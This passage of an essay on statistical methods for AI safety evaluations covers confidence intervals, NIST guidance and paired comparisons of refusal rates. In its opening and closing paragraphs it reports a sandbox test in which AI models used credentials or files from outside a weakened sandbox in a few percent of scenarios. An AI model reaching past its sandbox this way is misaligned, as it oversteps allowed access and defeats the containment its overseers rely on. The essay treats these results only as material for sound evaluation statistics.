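Denominators matter most when two rates are close. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. At 1,800 scenarios per model, that is a difference of three to five scenarios. If the two sets of results were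 independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, six times the observed gap. It would take about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to reliably detect a true difference of 0.2 points.

The same article gives a rate of 21% for Mythos 5.1. The difference from Mythos 5.2 on this kind of test is real, because it would exceed five standard errors even with a design effect of 10.

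Some results in the Mythos 5.2 card come with counts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, quotes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. A reader can calculate a Wilson interval of 57% to 93% from these counts. The number of teams would also be useful, because the card mentions expert teams and teammates may well give similar answers.

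### Official guidance

Much of the official guidance concerns capability tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Arawjo observes that such guidelines often call for intervals without recommending a method, and that those that do recommend one tend to assume large benchmarks.

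A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary of it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. These correspond to the earlier rates for a fixed list of prompts and for the wider population of prompts it represents. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to estimate and asks them to state their choice and their assumptions.

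NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can give each question its own difficulty, drawn from a shared distribution. These regressions gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they rely on more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On one task, results varied more between questions, so a tester would learn more from adding questions. On the other, repeated answers to the same question were less consistent, so collecting more of them would be more useful. A safety tester could use the same analysis to decide between more prompts and more answers per prompt.

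The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document explicitly excludes refusal tests, red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Some of its recommendations still apply to harm rates, including checking an automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample and using a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items.

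### Comparing two models

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their rates is statistically significant, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is the wrong way to compare them. Suppose two independent rates have the same standard error, *s*. Their 95% intervals overlap until the rates are 3.92*s* apart. The difference between the rates has a standard error of √2 *s*, so its own 95% interval excludes zero once they are 2.77*s* apart. When the two models' intervals only just touch, the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.006.

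Charts from AI companies can cause the opposite mistake. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post by Arawjo, says that the error bars on these charts usually show one standard error either way, often without a label. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. If two bars just touch, the rates are 2*s* apart, where *s* is the standard error of each rate, and the *p*-value is 0.16. A small gap between the bars is therefore weak evidence of a difference.

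Models usually answer the same prompts, which makes a better comparison possible. Some prompts are risky for both models, and looking at the difference on each prompt cancels out that shared risk. Arawjo's evalstats package therefore favours intervals for paired differences. For yes-or-no outcomes, a good choice is the interval that Bonett and Price published in 2012. If only the first model gives a harmful answer on *b* of the *n* prompts, and only the second does on *c*, the interval is

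$$\frac{b-c}{n+2}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+2}\left[\frac{b+c+2}{n+2}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n+2}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The Bonett–Price interval is the paired Wald interval after adding one imaginary prompt to each of the two counts of prompts where only one model gives a harmful answer. This matters when harms are rare. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on 2% of prompts where the other doesn't, and the reverse never happens. With 50 independent prompts, the paired Wald interval has 64% coverage, the same as the ordinary Wald interval at a true rate of 2% and for the same reason. The Bonett–Price interval has over 99.9%. If two models are equally harmful overall and each of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer from only one of them, its coverage is 97%. Arawjo reports that a Bayesian paired method designed for small samples gets worse beyond about 125 items, so it is a less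 convenient default.

*RefusalBench* shows that the choice of interval method and unit of analysis can change the conclusion. On prompts about moderately dangerous organisms, Opus 4.6 refused 91.5% of the time (Wilson interval 87.2% to 94.4%) and Opus 4.7 refused 96.2% (92.9% to 98.0%). These intervals overlap, but a Bonett–Price interval that counts each answer as a trial puts the increase at about 2 to 8 percentage points, which suggests a real change. When each prompt is counted once instead, only two of the 47 switched from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none switched back. The interval for the increase then runs from −4 to 12 points, so it is unclear whether the newer model refuses more prompts of this kind.

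The evidence is much stronger across all 141 prompts, where 23 switched to refusal and none switched back. The interval for the increase is 10 to 22 points by prompt and 13 to 18 points if each answer counts separately. The by-prompt figures use the majority of five answers, so they describe the share of prompts that a model usually refuses. A tester who wants the average refusal rate per response should average the answers to each prompt and compare those averages. If prompts share templates, the tester should compare average rates for each template.

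Pairing the results by scenario wouldn't establish a difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in the sandbox test. Assuming they differed by five scenarios out of 1,800, the interval for the difference would run from −0.57 to +0.01 percentage points if Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials only in scenarios where Opus 5.5 also did, and from −1.5 to +0.9 if they never did so in the same scenario. Both intervals include zero, and similarities between scenarios would probably widen them.
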